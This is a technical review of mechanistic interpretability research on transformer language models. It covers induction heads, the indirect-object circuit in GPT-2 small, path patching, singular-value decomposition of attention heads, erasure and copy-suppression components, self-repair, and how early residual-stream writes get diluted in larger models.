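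"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads in large models by behaviour alone and could not trace their mechanism through MLP layers. It tested removing heads only in small models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence that they account for most in-context learning in larger models was correlational.

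Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of induction heads that use a different mechanism, Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. In the kettle example, an earlier head at position 6 attends to the previous "copper", at position 2, and copies that position into the stream at position 6. The induction head uses this to form a query for the next position, 3, and attends to "kettle". This works only if the stream contains information about positions, as it does in GPT-2 but did not in the two-layer model.

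Judging by its weights, GPT-2 small also has the K-composition route. Wang found that the same previous-token head in layer 4 had the highest K-composition score of any earlier head with each of the model's five induction heads. V-composition was mostly weak, with 65% of head pairs scoring well below chance and 25% well above it.

Wang also tested 30 heads linked by their weights, including the five induction heads. The test compared how well GPT-2 small predicts the first and second copies of a random sequence. Replacing the output of all 30 heads with its average removed 94.7% of the advantage on the second copy, while doing the same to random groups of equal size removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the other heads in the group also contribute, but this experiment does not show which heads read from which.

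Removing the earlier head is a more direct test of whether induction depends on it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) ran this test in masked diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Removing either the first-layer head that attends to the previous token or the one that attends to the next token caused a large drop in induction. Removing any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect.

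The result was less clear in an ordinary language model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) studied a 124-million-parameter model that correctly completed 16.1% of random-token patterns. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered that share by 5 to 10 percentage points, but removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. The model has at least nine previous-token heads, so the others may have supplied the same information.

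More recent work shows that induction heads are important for in-context learning but don't explain all of it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. In all three models tested, removing function-vector heads did more damage to the ability to learn a task from a few examples. Removing induction heads did more damage to the other measure of in-context learning, which is how much predictions improve over the course of a text.

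In these larger models, the two heads can be in adjacent layers. The previous-token head that Wang identified in GPT-2 small is in layer 4, and the head with the highest induction score in Ji-An and colleagues' test is in layer 5. In Pythia 1B, Xu highlights a previous-token head in layer 3 and an induction head in layer 4. Induction heads show one component reading another's output, with behaviour that depends on it. But the record of the previous token may need to last for only one layer, and the most complete account of the mechanism comes from a two-layer toy model.

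## Narrow channels between distant heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small contains a chain of heads, longer than the pairs that perform induction, that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification and trace the chain from the lowest layer almost to the top. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two scores (the logit difference) was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

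### From the repeated name to the answer

The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and then output the other name. Three types of head perform most of this computation. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Type of head | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
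| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | the name it attends to |

The duplicate-token heads write to the stream at the second "John". The inhibition heads move what they write to the stream at "to" (value composition). The name movers then use it in their queries (query composition), so they attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Two induction heads do the same job as the duplicate-token heads, with help from previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The full circuit has 26 heads.

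The inhibition heads could be sending the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the first name"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same names but with the first two swapped, the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With P = 1 for the original position and −1 for the opposite one, and T = 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the opposite name, the results roughly fit

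logit difference = 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, so the inhibition heads mostly send a word's position rather than the word itself.

### Patching a single path

Patching a head's whole output affects everything after it. To test whether one particular head uses another's output, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Suppose the sender is head 8.6 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9. The method takes four runs:

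1. The model reads the original sentence, and the researchers save every head's output.
2. It reads a version with three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Tom went to the store. Lucy gave a drink to", and they save the sender's output.
3. It reads the original sentence again. The researchers fix every head's output to its value from the first run, except the sender's, which they take from the second. They save the query that head 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
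4. It reads the original sentence once more with only that query replaced. Everything after it runs normally, and they measure the change in the logit difference.

A change in the fourth run means that the receiver uses what the sender wrote and that the answer depends on it. No other head can have passed the information on, because the third run holds them all fixed. But the MLP layers between the two heads recompute their outputs in that run, so the information may have passed through one of them, and the method doesn't prove that the sender's vector stayed in the stream unchanged.

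Path patching with the name movers' queries as receivers identified four heads, the inhibition heads. Patching all four paths at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then made the inhibition heads' values the receivers and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving these earlier heads' outputs the wrong position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from doing so directly at the inhibition heads. Head 0.1 is in the lowest layer and the first inhibition heads are in layer 7, so this part of the signal crosses six layers without another head relaying it. But the step from head 8.6 to head 9.9 is between adjacent layers.

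The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, but it isn't complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 3.09.

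### Splitting a head into 64 parts

Path patching shows that a connection exists but not which directions in the residual stream it uses. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these directions in the weights. They began with the composition score, but pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They then applied singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

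W = s₀ · u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ · u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts. Each part of an OV matrix reads the stream along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength s, and writes it along another. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions. Each part has rank one, meaning its output always lies on a single line.

Scoring each of the sender's parts separately helps when two heads each use 64 directions equally strongly but share only one. The composition score for the whole heads is then below chance, because it averages one strong connection with 63 absent ones. With separate scores, the part that writes in the shared direction gets 1/8, or 0.125, and the other 63 get zero.

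Real heads showed a similar pattern. Part 2 of head 8.6 (8.6.2 in the paper) had a composition score with name mover 9.9 about five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant part. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the inhibition heads through two dominant parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

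To test whether the model uses these parts, Merullo and colleagues deleted them from the weights one at a time. They measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring part of an inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, but doing so in head 7.3 had little effect.

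A reduction of 7 to 14% is modest, but it comes from removing one of 64 parts in one of four heads that do similar work. A more informative test kept only the top-scoring part of each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four parts out of 256 preserved nearly half of it. Keeping the part with the largest strength s in each head instead gave a score of only 0.04, so the part a head writes most strongly is not the one the name mover uses.

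### Switching the avoided name

A part's output lies on a line, so researchers can replace it with any point on that line. Merullo and colleagues tested part 8.10.1 this way on 100 sentences that mention the right name first and 100 that mention it second, replacing head 8.10's whole output with the part's write direction multiplied by a number they chose. Moving one way along the line made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Random heads and other parts didn't have this effect.

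The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about John or Mary. The direction therefore encodes position for any pair of names, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that position is the main signal. Adding vectors along head 3.0's two directions to the stream at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, also changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

### Crowding in a three-dimensional list index

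Distinguishing between two names takes only one bit of information. Merullo and colleagues designed the laundry list task to test longer lists. Each prompt names some objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

With more than two objects, changing one part could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. The researchers therefore varied the top parts of three inhibition heads together, leaving out head 7.3. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each direction, for a total of 9,261 combinations, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most.

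The resulting three-dimensional space was divided into regions, one for each place in the list. The first and last objects had large regions, and each additional object added a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues think this crowding helps explain why the model does worse on longer lists and tends to choose the last object.

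They then set the three parts to values in the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and with eight it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Gains were often more than 20 percentage points. But the researchers had to know where the answer was in the list to choose the region, so the intervention is not a general way to improve the model. The result shows that the space controls which object the model retrieves, and that the unmodified model often fails to reach the right region.

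The link between crowding and errors is less certain. Both increase as lists grow, but longer lists might also make it harder for the model to tell which object is missing, among other things. OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also did worse on longer lists, though more gradually, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the same. A global workspace also needs limited capacity, but here the limit is in one channel with one known use.

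### No narrow channel for induction

Merullo and colleagues found nothing comparable for key composition. When they used the same method to decompose the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, no part stood out.

This is surprising because induction heads are the best-established case of one head using another's output. A likely explanation is that the two messages differ in size. An inhibition head has to indicate one of two names, while a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before. A message that large probably needs many directions, so no single part should dominate. This would also explain why the undecomposed score works better for induction, where it linked the layer 4 previous-token head to the induction heads in Wang's map.

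*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak evidence in the same direction from another model, where several heads attend to the previous token and mostly write to different subspaces. Narrow channels may therefore be typical of simple control signals rather than of communication between heads in general.

### What later work confirms and disputes

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, reached a similar result independently. They traced GPT-2 small on 256 indirect-object prompts, decomposing the receiving head's QK matrix instead of the sender's OV matrix, which splits an attention score into 64 terms. After they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, typically 20 or fewer remained, and often only two or three. Merullo and colleagues identified fixed parts from the weights, but here the important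 terms changed with the input, so a receiver may use different narrow channels on different texts.

A more basic dispute concerns experiments that patch a subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can change the output through a route the model does not normally use. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third value normally carries x to the output. If x is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, the same as for x = 5, although the third value has not changed. The patch uses variation in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second,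 which does affect the output but is normally always 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average. A direction found by training scored 46.7%, but only 13.5% once they removed the component of it that cannot affect the residual stream. Patching the entire MLP layer scored −8%. A trained direction in the residual stream after layer 8 scored 140.7%, and still scored 127.5% after a similar check. They concluded that this second direction does represent the position signal.

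Merullo and colleagues' inhibition directions scored 97.5% and flipped the prediction in 35% of cases. They compared this with a score of −8% for an MLP layer that contributes little to the task. Patching the whole residual stream after layer 8 is a better comparison. It scored 123.6% and flipped 54.8% of predictions, so a few directions taken from the weights still account for much of the effect.

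Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They calculate that even the third value in the toy network, which does carry the signal, loses 80% of its effect when the component that cannot affect the output is removed. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, but rescaling also does this for the misleading direction, so the toy network can't be used to determine whether the check works.

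Wu and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small are more relevant to narrow channels. A single direction in the stream after layer 8 could switch the position signal in about 70% of cases. No single head in layer 8 could do this at all, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together switched it in less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. This is compatible with a narrow channel, because several heads can each add a little to the same signal. Their measure counts only complete switches, so it does not register a head that moves the scores halfway.

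The latest objection concerns cases where patching part of a vector has a larger effect than patching the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest has the opposite effect. They found that directions trained to have a large effect often exceed the whole, and that most of the excess disappears with a different training objective. This casts doubt on the size of the 140.7%, which is above the 123.6% for the whole stream. It is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues, who did not train their directions and whose 97.5% is below the whole. The experiments that move a part far along its line are more open to criticism, because the model may never produce such values itself.

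Evidence from other models is limited. Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head in Pythia-160m, 6.6, which connects to name mover 9.5 mainly through a single part. Their method needs a fixed QK matrix. Models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama 2, do not have one because they rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used a different method on a task about what characters in a story believe, and also found late heads that use pointer and address information in particular subspaces to retrieve an answer.

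### Addressed messages or broadcast

A signal in the stream can work like an addressed message, which a few particular components read, or like a broadcast, which many different components can read. The inhibition signal is closer to an addressed message. Four heads write it, each mainly along one direction, and the main heads known to read it are three name movers that all do the same job. The duplicate signal uses two directions, and the inhibition heads are its known readers.

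The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, especially in lists, where the model has to avoid repeating an item. The channel is therefore useful in several tasks, but that doesn't make it a broadcast, because the receiver still uses the signal for the same purpose. Some of the sharing goes the other way, with many senders and one receiver. Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 has a stronger connection to head 9.9 than any inhibition head does. Head 8.3 seems to point to words that fit the current context, such as "book" after "reading". Adding its signal raised head 9.9's attention to those words from 9% to 12% on average, though not consistently.

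The short list of receivers may partly reflect how researchers searched. Merullo and colleagues considered only one name mover, for simplicity, and researchers found the backup name movers only after removing the main ones. Makelov and colleagues suspect that their trained direction worked better than one based on the three name movers alone because other late heads read it too. They also looked for a direction in the stream after layer 8 that has no effect on the queries of any later head, and found none. Franco and Crovella report that most earlier heads write at least a little into the subspaces that a given later head reads. No channel is therefore strictly private, and a message is addressed only in the sense that few components respond to it strongly enough to matter.

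To find a broadcast, a study would have to trace one piece of content to every later component and count how many use it for different purposes. The circuit studies instead start from one behaviour and work backwards, which makes them more likely to find dedicated routes. Wang started from the whole model and asked whether heads share channels or use private ones. Wang combined the scores of all heads to identify a two-dimensional subspace, and deleting it removed 82 to 96% of induction ability in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. That subspace is a better candidate for a widely shared channel than the inhibition signal, but the loss of induction does not show that components with other functions read the same content there.

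## Components that erase what earlier ones wrote

A component's output stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, and some trained components seem to cancel what earlier ones wrote. Elhage and colleagues noticed two signs of this in 2021. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, so they wrote against the direction they read. Some attention heads attended mostly to the present token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. Nelson Elhage's discovery of the neurons helped lead the group to describe the stream as a communication channel.

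Suppose a head gives all its attention to the current token, and its OV matrix has an eigenvalue λ along some direction. If the stream contains an amount c along that direction, the head adds λc, which leaves (1 + λ)c. Nothing remains if λ = −1, half remains if λ = −0.5, and the content keeps its size but changes sign if λ = −2.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that these components might manage memory by clearing old messages, because so many components compete for space in the stream. They also noted that the same components might delete content only in certain contexts, as part of the computation itself. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues still listed memory management as a hypothesis. They also report that the length of the stream's vector grows exponentially over the layers in several language models. Because of normalisation, this growth makes old content fade even if nothing removes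 it, so fading alone doesn't show that components actively erase old messages.

### A head whose output disappears

The clearest evidence comes from GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) define erasure as a sequence in which one component writes to the stream, later components read what it wrote, and then an erasing component reads it and writes its negative.

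To track how much of an output b is present in another vector a, they use the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Suppose the stream is x = (0, 0, 0, 7) and a head writes b = (3, 4, 0, 0), so that ‖b‖² = 25. The ratio (x · b) / ‖b‖² is 0 before the write and (9 + 16) / 25 = 1 after it. If a later head writes (−2.7, −3.6, 0, 0), that write has a ratio of (−8.1 − 14.4) / 25 = −0.9 and leaves the stream at (0.3, 0.4, 0, 7), with a ratio of 0.1. The measure can mislead, because an unrelated component that then adds (5, 0, 0, 0) raises the stream's ratio by 15 / 25 to 0.7 without restoring the original message.

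Janiak and colleagues calculated the ratio for every component on 300 samples of the training data. Head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) was the most striking case. The median ratio of the stream to its output was about 1 after the head wrote, stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of layer 2's eight heads consistently wrote against head 0.2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes wrote more than was needed to cancel the output.

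To test whether the six heads write in the opposite direction because they read head 0.2's output, the researchers subtracted that output from the input to the heads' values and left their queries and keys unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. The heads therefore read head 0.2's output by value composition and write most of its negative. The ratio still fell later in the patched run, so components after these heads probably help erase the output too.

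The study identifies the component that wrote the content and those that erased it, but none that used it in between. The MLPs in layers 0 and 1 and the attention heads in layer 1 all had access to it, but the experiments don't test whether any of them responded to it. The experiments show communication between distant components only in that the erasers read the content.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies a tiny model that sorts lists. The model's first MLP layer reads the output of the first attention layer. No later component erases that output, although researchers could delete it from the stream immediately after the MLP layer without losing anything the predictions needed.

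### Misplaced credit for predictions

Erasure complicates direct logit attribution, a common way to work out what a component does. The method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to get its contribution to each vocabulary token's score. These contributions add up to the score, but a single one can be misleading. If head 0.2 adds 1 to a token's score and the heads in layer 2 take away 0.9, head 0.2's attribution is still the full 1.

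Such opposing terms are common in GELU-4L. Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 texts and calculated how much each component contributed to the difference between the two tokens' scores. Head 0.2's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the layer 2 heads' response to it. On average, the response cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

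They then designed prompts to mislead the method. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's top prediction is "bottom", followed by "top". Direct logit attribution credits head 0.2 with a substantial share of that preference. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its attributed contribution hardly changed, so it couldn't have been using the cupboard sentence to choose between the two words. The other heads with high attributions on these prompts lost much of that attribution when given unrelated text.

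This result also suggests that some of what the layer 2 heads remove may be a fixed offset, which carries no information about the input. If head 0.2 pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text, part of its output must be nearly constant. Janiak and colleagues had picked "bottom" because it consistently aligned with the head's output, so other parts of that output may well vary.

### Neurons with opposed weights in larger models

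Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for similar behaviour in OPT, a family of models with up to 66 billion parameters. They found neurons in the lower half of these networks that respond to just a few tokens, usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of them. Over 80% of such neurons write output that lowers the score of the token that activates them. One neuron in layer 5 responds to "weather", raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather".

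Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current token, whereas the usual view had been that later additions simply bury it. Explicit removal would be a case of clearing stale content. But they inferred it from the neurons' effect on vocabulary scores, which could also be a way of improving the prediction. Words rarely repeat immediately, so lowering the score of "weather" straight after "weather" makes the prediction better.

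Most newer models use gated neurons, which read two directions in the stream and multiply the results. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of these neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. In the early-middle layers, neurons mostly wrote in roughly the direction they read, strengthening it or adding something related. In the last layers, the median neuron wrote slightly against the direction it read, but only a minority of neurons had clearly opposed weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, and more than 80% of those were of a single type that strengthens that direction.

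Gerstner and Schütze describe one such neuron in detail. It is in the final layer of OLMo-7B and removes the direction for "again". It is often strongly active on punctuation where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may prevent the model from choosing a similar but wrong word. Where "again" is plausible, the same neuron can reinforce it. They did not test any of these neurons by removing them. However, no later layer can use the space that a final-layer neuron frees, so whatever it deletes can only affect the prediction.

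Unlike these newer models, GPT-2 has its opposed-weight neurons mostly in early layers. Its late layers also contain neurons that lower the scores of a particular set of tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) calls these suppression neurons and reports much the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. According to Gerstner and Schütze, suppression neurons tend to be active when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. They seem to adjust a prediction, which has little to do with what earlier components wrote.

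### Losing the pieces of a word

The best candidate for stale content in a larger model is the identity of word fragments. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", which have little to do with the word's meaning. Once the model has combined them, information about the individual tokens may no longer be useful.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from the stream at each layer. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this effect. The drop appeared in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on prompts about facts and on Wikipedia text.

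They also tried to use the drop to discover which sequences a model treats as single words. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or names. In Llama-3-8b, only 5% were, although some of the others were recognisable expressions such as "gold medalists". Llama-3-8b's token vocabulary is four times as large, so it splits fewer words.

The timing fits the idea that models discard fragments after use. But the experiment measured what a probe can decode and did not identify any component that removes the fragments. The model could have re-encoded them in a form the probes were not trained to decode. In principle, some trace of them must remain, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts produce different internal vectors.

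### A head that suppresses copying

Researchers know in much more detail what head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses and how. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues call this copy suppression (*Copy Suppression*, 2023).

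They first checked the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token makes the head attend most to that token. They then removed everything the head does except this mechanism and ran the model on ordinary web text. The mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output probabilities.

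Head 10.7 works differently from the layer 2 heads in GELU-4L, which read the earlier output through their values and write its negative. Head 10.7 reads the earlier prediction through its query and takes what it writes from the previous occurrence of the word. Most of its effect on the loss reaches the output without passing through later components. Both facts suggest that the head corrects a prediction.

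One possible benefit of this erasure is better calibration, meaning the model's confidence more closely matches how often it is right. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, while head 10.7 makes it less so.

But they also write that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would imply the reverse, so the evidence on calibration is unclear. They caution that any such effect may be incidental, since the head could have formed simply to counter crude copying by earlier heads.

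### Why removing a component can do little damage

If a component erases part of an earlier component's output, removing the earlier one also stops the erasure. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to a token's score and a later one adds −0.7x in response. Removing the early component lowers the score by only 0.3x, because the −0.7x disappears too.

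This is one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier part. For example, when GPT-2 small loses its three name movers, head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, account for 39% of the repair, according to McDougall and colleagues. Both heads normally suppress the name that the name movers predict, and they do so less when the name movers are gone.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with output from other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. They suggest that these MLP layers perform erasure or memory management. But the layers act against the answer the model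 is about to give, which is still in use, so they seem better described as moderating an overconfident prediction.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. Repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied a great deal from token to token. Some of it did not involve any component responding at all. Removing a head usually shortens the stream's vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after, the change in a token's score is

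(S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for 30% of a removed head's direct effect.

They traced another part of the repair to small sets of erasing neurons in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. A general clean-up mechanism would probably use the same neurons more consistently. Again, no later layer could use any space it freed in the final layer.

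### Layers that partly reverse the previous layer

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in many current models routinely reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. They compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next one adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the next layer cancels about a fifth of the previous layer's output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

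The effect depends on the earlier layer's output. When the researchers scaled that output up or down in the next layer's input, the opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. The effect is also selective. For Llama 3.1 8B, they calculated how a small change in a layer's input changes what it adds, then examined the directions in which the previous layer wrote most strongly. The eigenvalues clustered around −1, which means complete removal, and around 0.5, which means reinforcement.

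This is difficult to explain as memory management. If the purpose were to free space for reuse, a message should stay in place until every layer that uses it has read it. But most of the reversal happens in the next layer, and layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

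They did not test this proposal directly, but some of their observations fit it. Reversals are most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, and they become more frequent as the context gets longer. The pattern is absent early in training and develops later, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

### Scarce space or correction

The best-known explanation of erasure is that it frees scarce space, but this explanation has the least direct support. It predicts that models remove content after other components have used it, and that later components write new content in the same directions. The GELU-4L study and the loss of word fragments in Llama are compatible with the first part, though neither identifies the components that used the content. None of these studies shows that anything reuses the space.

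Blocking erasure would be a good test of whether space in the stream is scarce. If it is, leaving old content there should make later messages harder to read and predictions worse. Janiak and colleagues blocked most of the erasure of head 0.2's output, but they reported only how much of the output remained, not the effect on the model's loss.

Conditional deletion explains more of the evidence from large models, including why some layers remove parts of the previous layer's output and reinforce others, and why different neurons do the erasing on different prompts. Calibration explains erasure mainly near the output, where copy suppression and the late MLP layers lower the scores of likely tokens. One component could serve more than one purpose, since deleting a wrong guess also frees the direction it occupied.

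The reason models erase content matters for the comparison with a global workspace, which needs limited capacity. If models erased content because they had run out of room, erasure would be evidence of such a limit. But a model with plenty of room would still benefit from deleting wrong guesses. The experiments in GELU-4L and on adjacent layers support the simpler claim that later components read what earlier ones wrote, because in both cases changing the earlier output changes the response. In the larger models, though, the layer that reads the output is usually the next one.

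## How much late layers depend on early ones in larger models

Layers in Llama 3 and Gemma respond to what the layer just before them wrote, but this doesn't establish whether late layers in large models also use what the first layers wrote dozens of layers earlier. An early write can remain in the stream unchanged and still be hard for late layers to read, because later writes make up most of the vector. Some researchers have studied this by skipping layers and recording which later ones change. Others have built transformers with a different kind of stream, and their results indicate whether better access to early layers improves predictions.

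### How an early write gets diluted

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why the stream grows. Each component normalises its input, so before training all components add vectors of about the same length. If these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the stream has length 2 after four vectors and length 10 after a hundred, compared with 100 after a hundred if they all point the same way.

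Suppose an early layer writes 3 along one direction of a 10,000-dimensional stream, and no later layer changes it. If the stream has length 10 when layer 5 reads it, scaling the vector to length 1 turns the 3 into 0.3. If the stream has length 100 at layer 60, the same write becomes 0.03. (RMSNorm scales this vector to length 100 rather than 1, which multiplies both numbers by 100.)

Interference from the rest of the stream makes the message harder to read at layer 60 than at layer 5. If the rest of the stream points in a random direction, its typical overlap with the message's direction is 0.01. Before rescaling, the interference is therefore about 0.1 at layer 5 and about 1 at layer 60, while the message is 3 at both. The rescaling alone does no harm. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the final normalisation as one common scale on every component's output, so it leaves their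 proportions unchanged. Layer 60 could make up for the rescaling by reading with weights ten times as large, but these would amplify the interference as much as the message.

Training can counteract this by giving later layers larger weights, although weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages it. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly and the layers' outputs grew more slowly. The length of a layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

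People use "dilution" to mean both that early content gets buried and that late layers have little influence on the stream, but these two effects partly work against each other. A perpendicular write one-tenth as long as the stream lengthens the stream by only 0.5%, so a layer that writes this weakly hardly dilutes earlier content. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, an early write probably loses most of its share of the stream in the first half of the layers.

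### Skipping a layer

To measure how much one layer depends on another, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally, then ran it again without layer s. For each later layer l they calculated

C(s, l) = ‖Δ(l) − Δ′(l)‖ / ‖Δ(l)‖

where Δ(l) is what layer l adds to the stream in the normal run and Δ′(l) is what it adds when layer s is missing. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 1), the score is 3/5 = 0.6. They took the highest score over all tokens of ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

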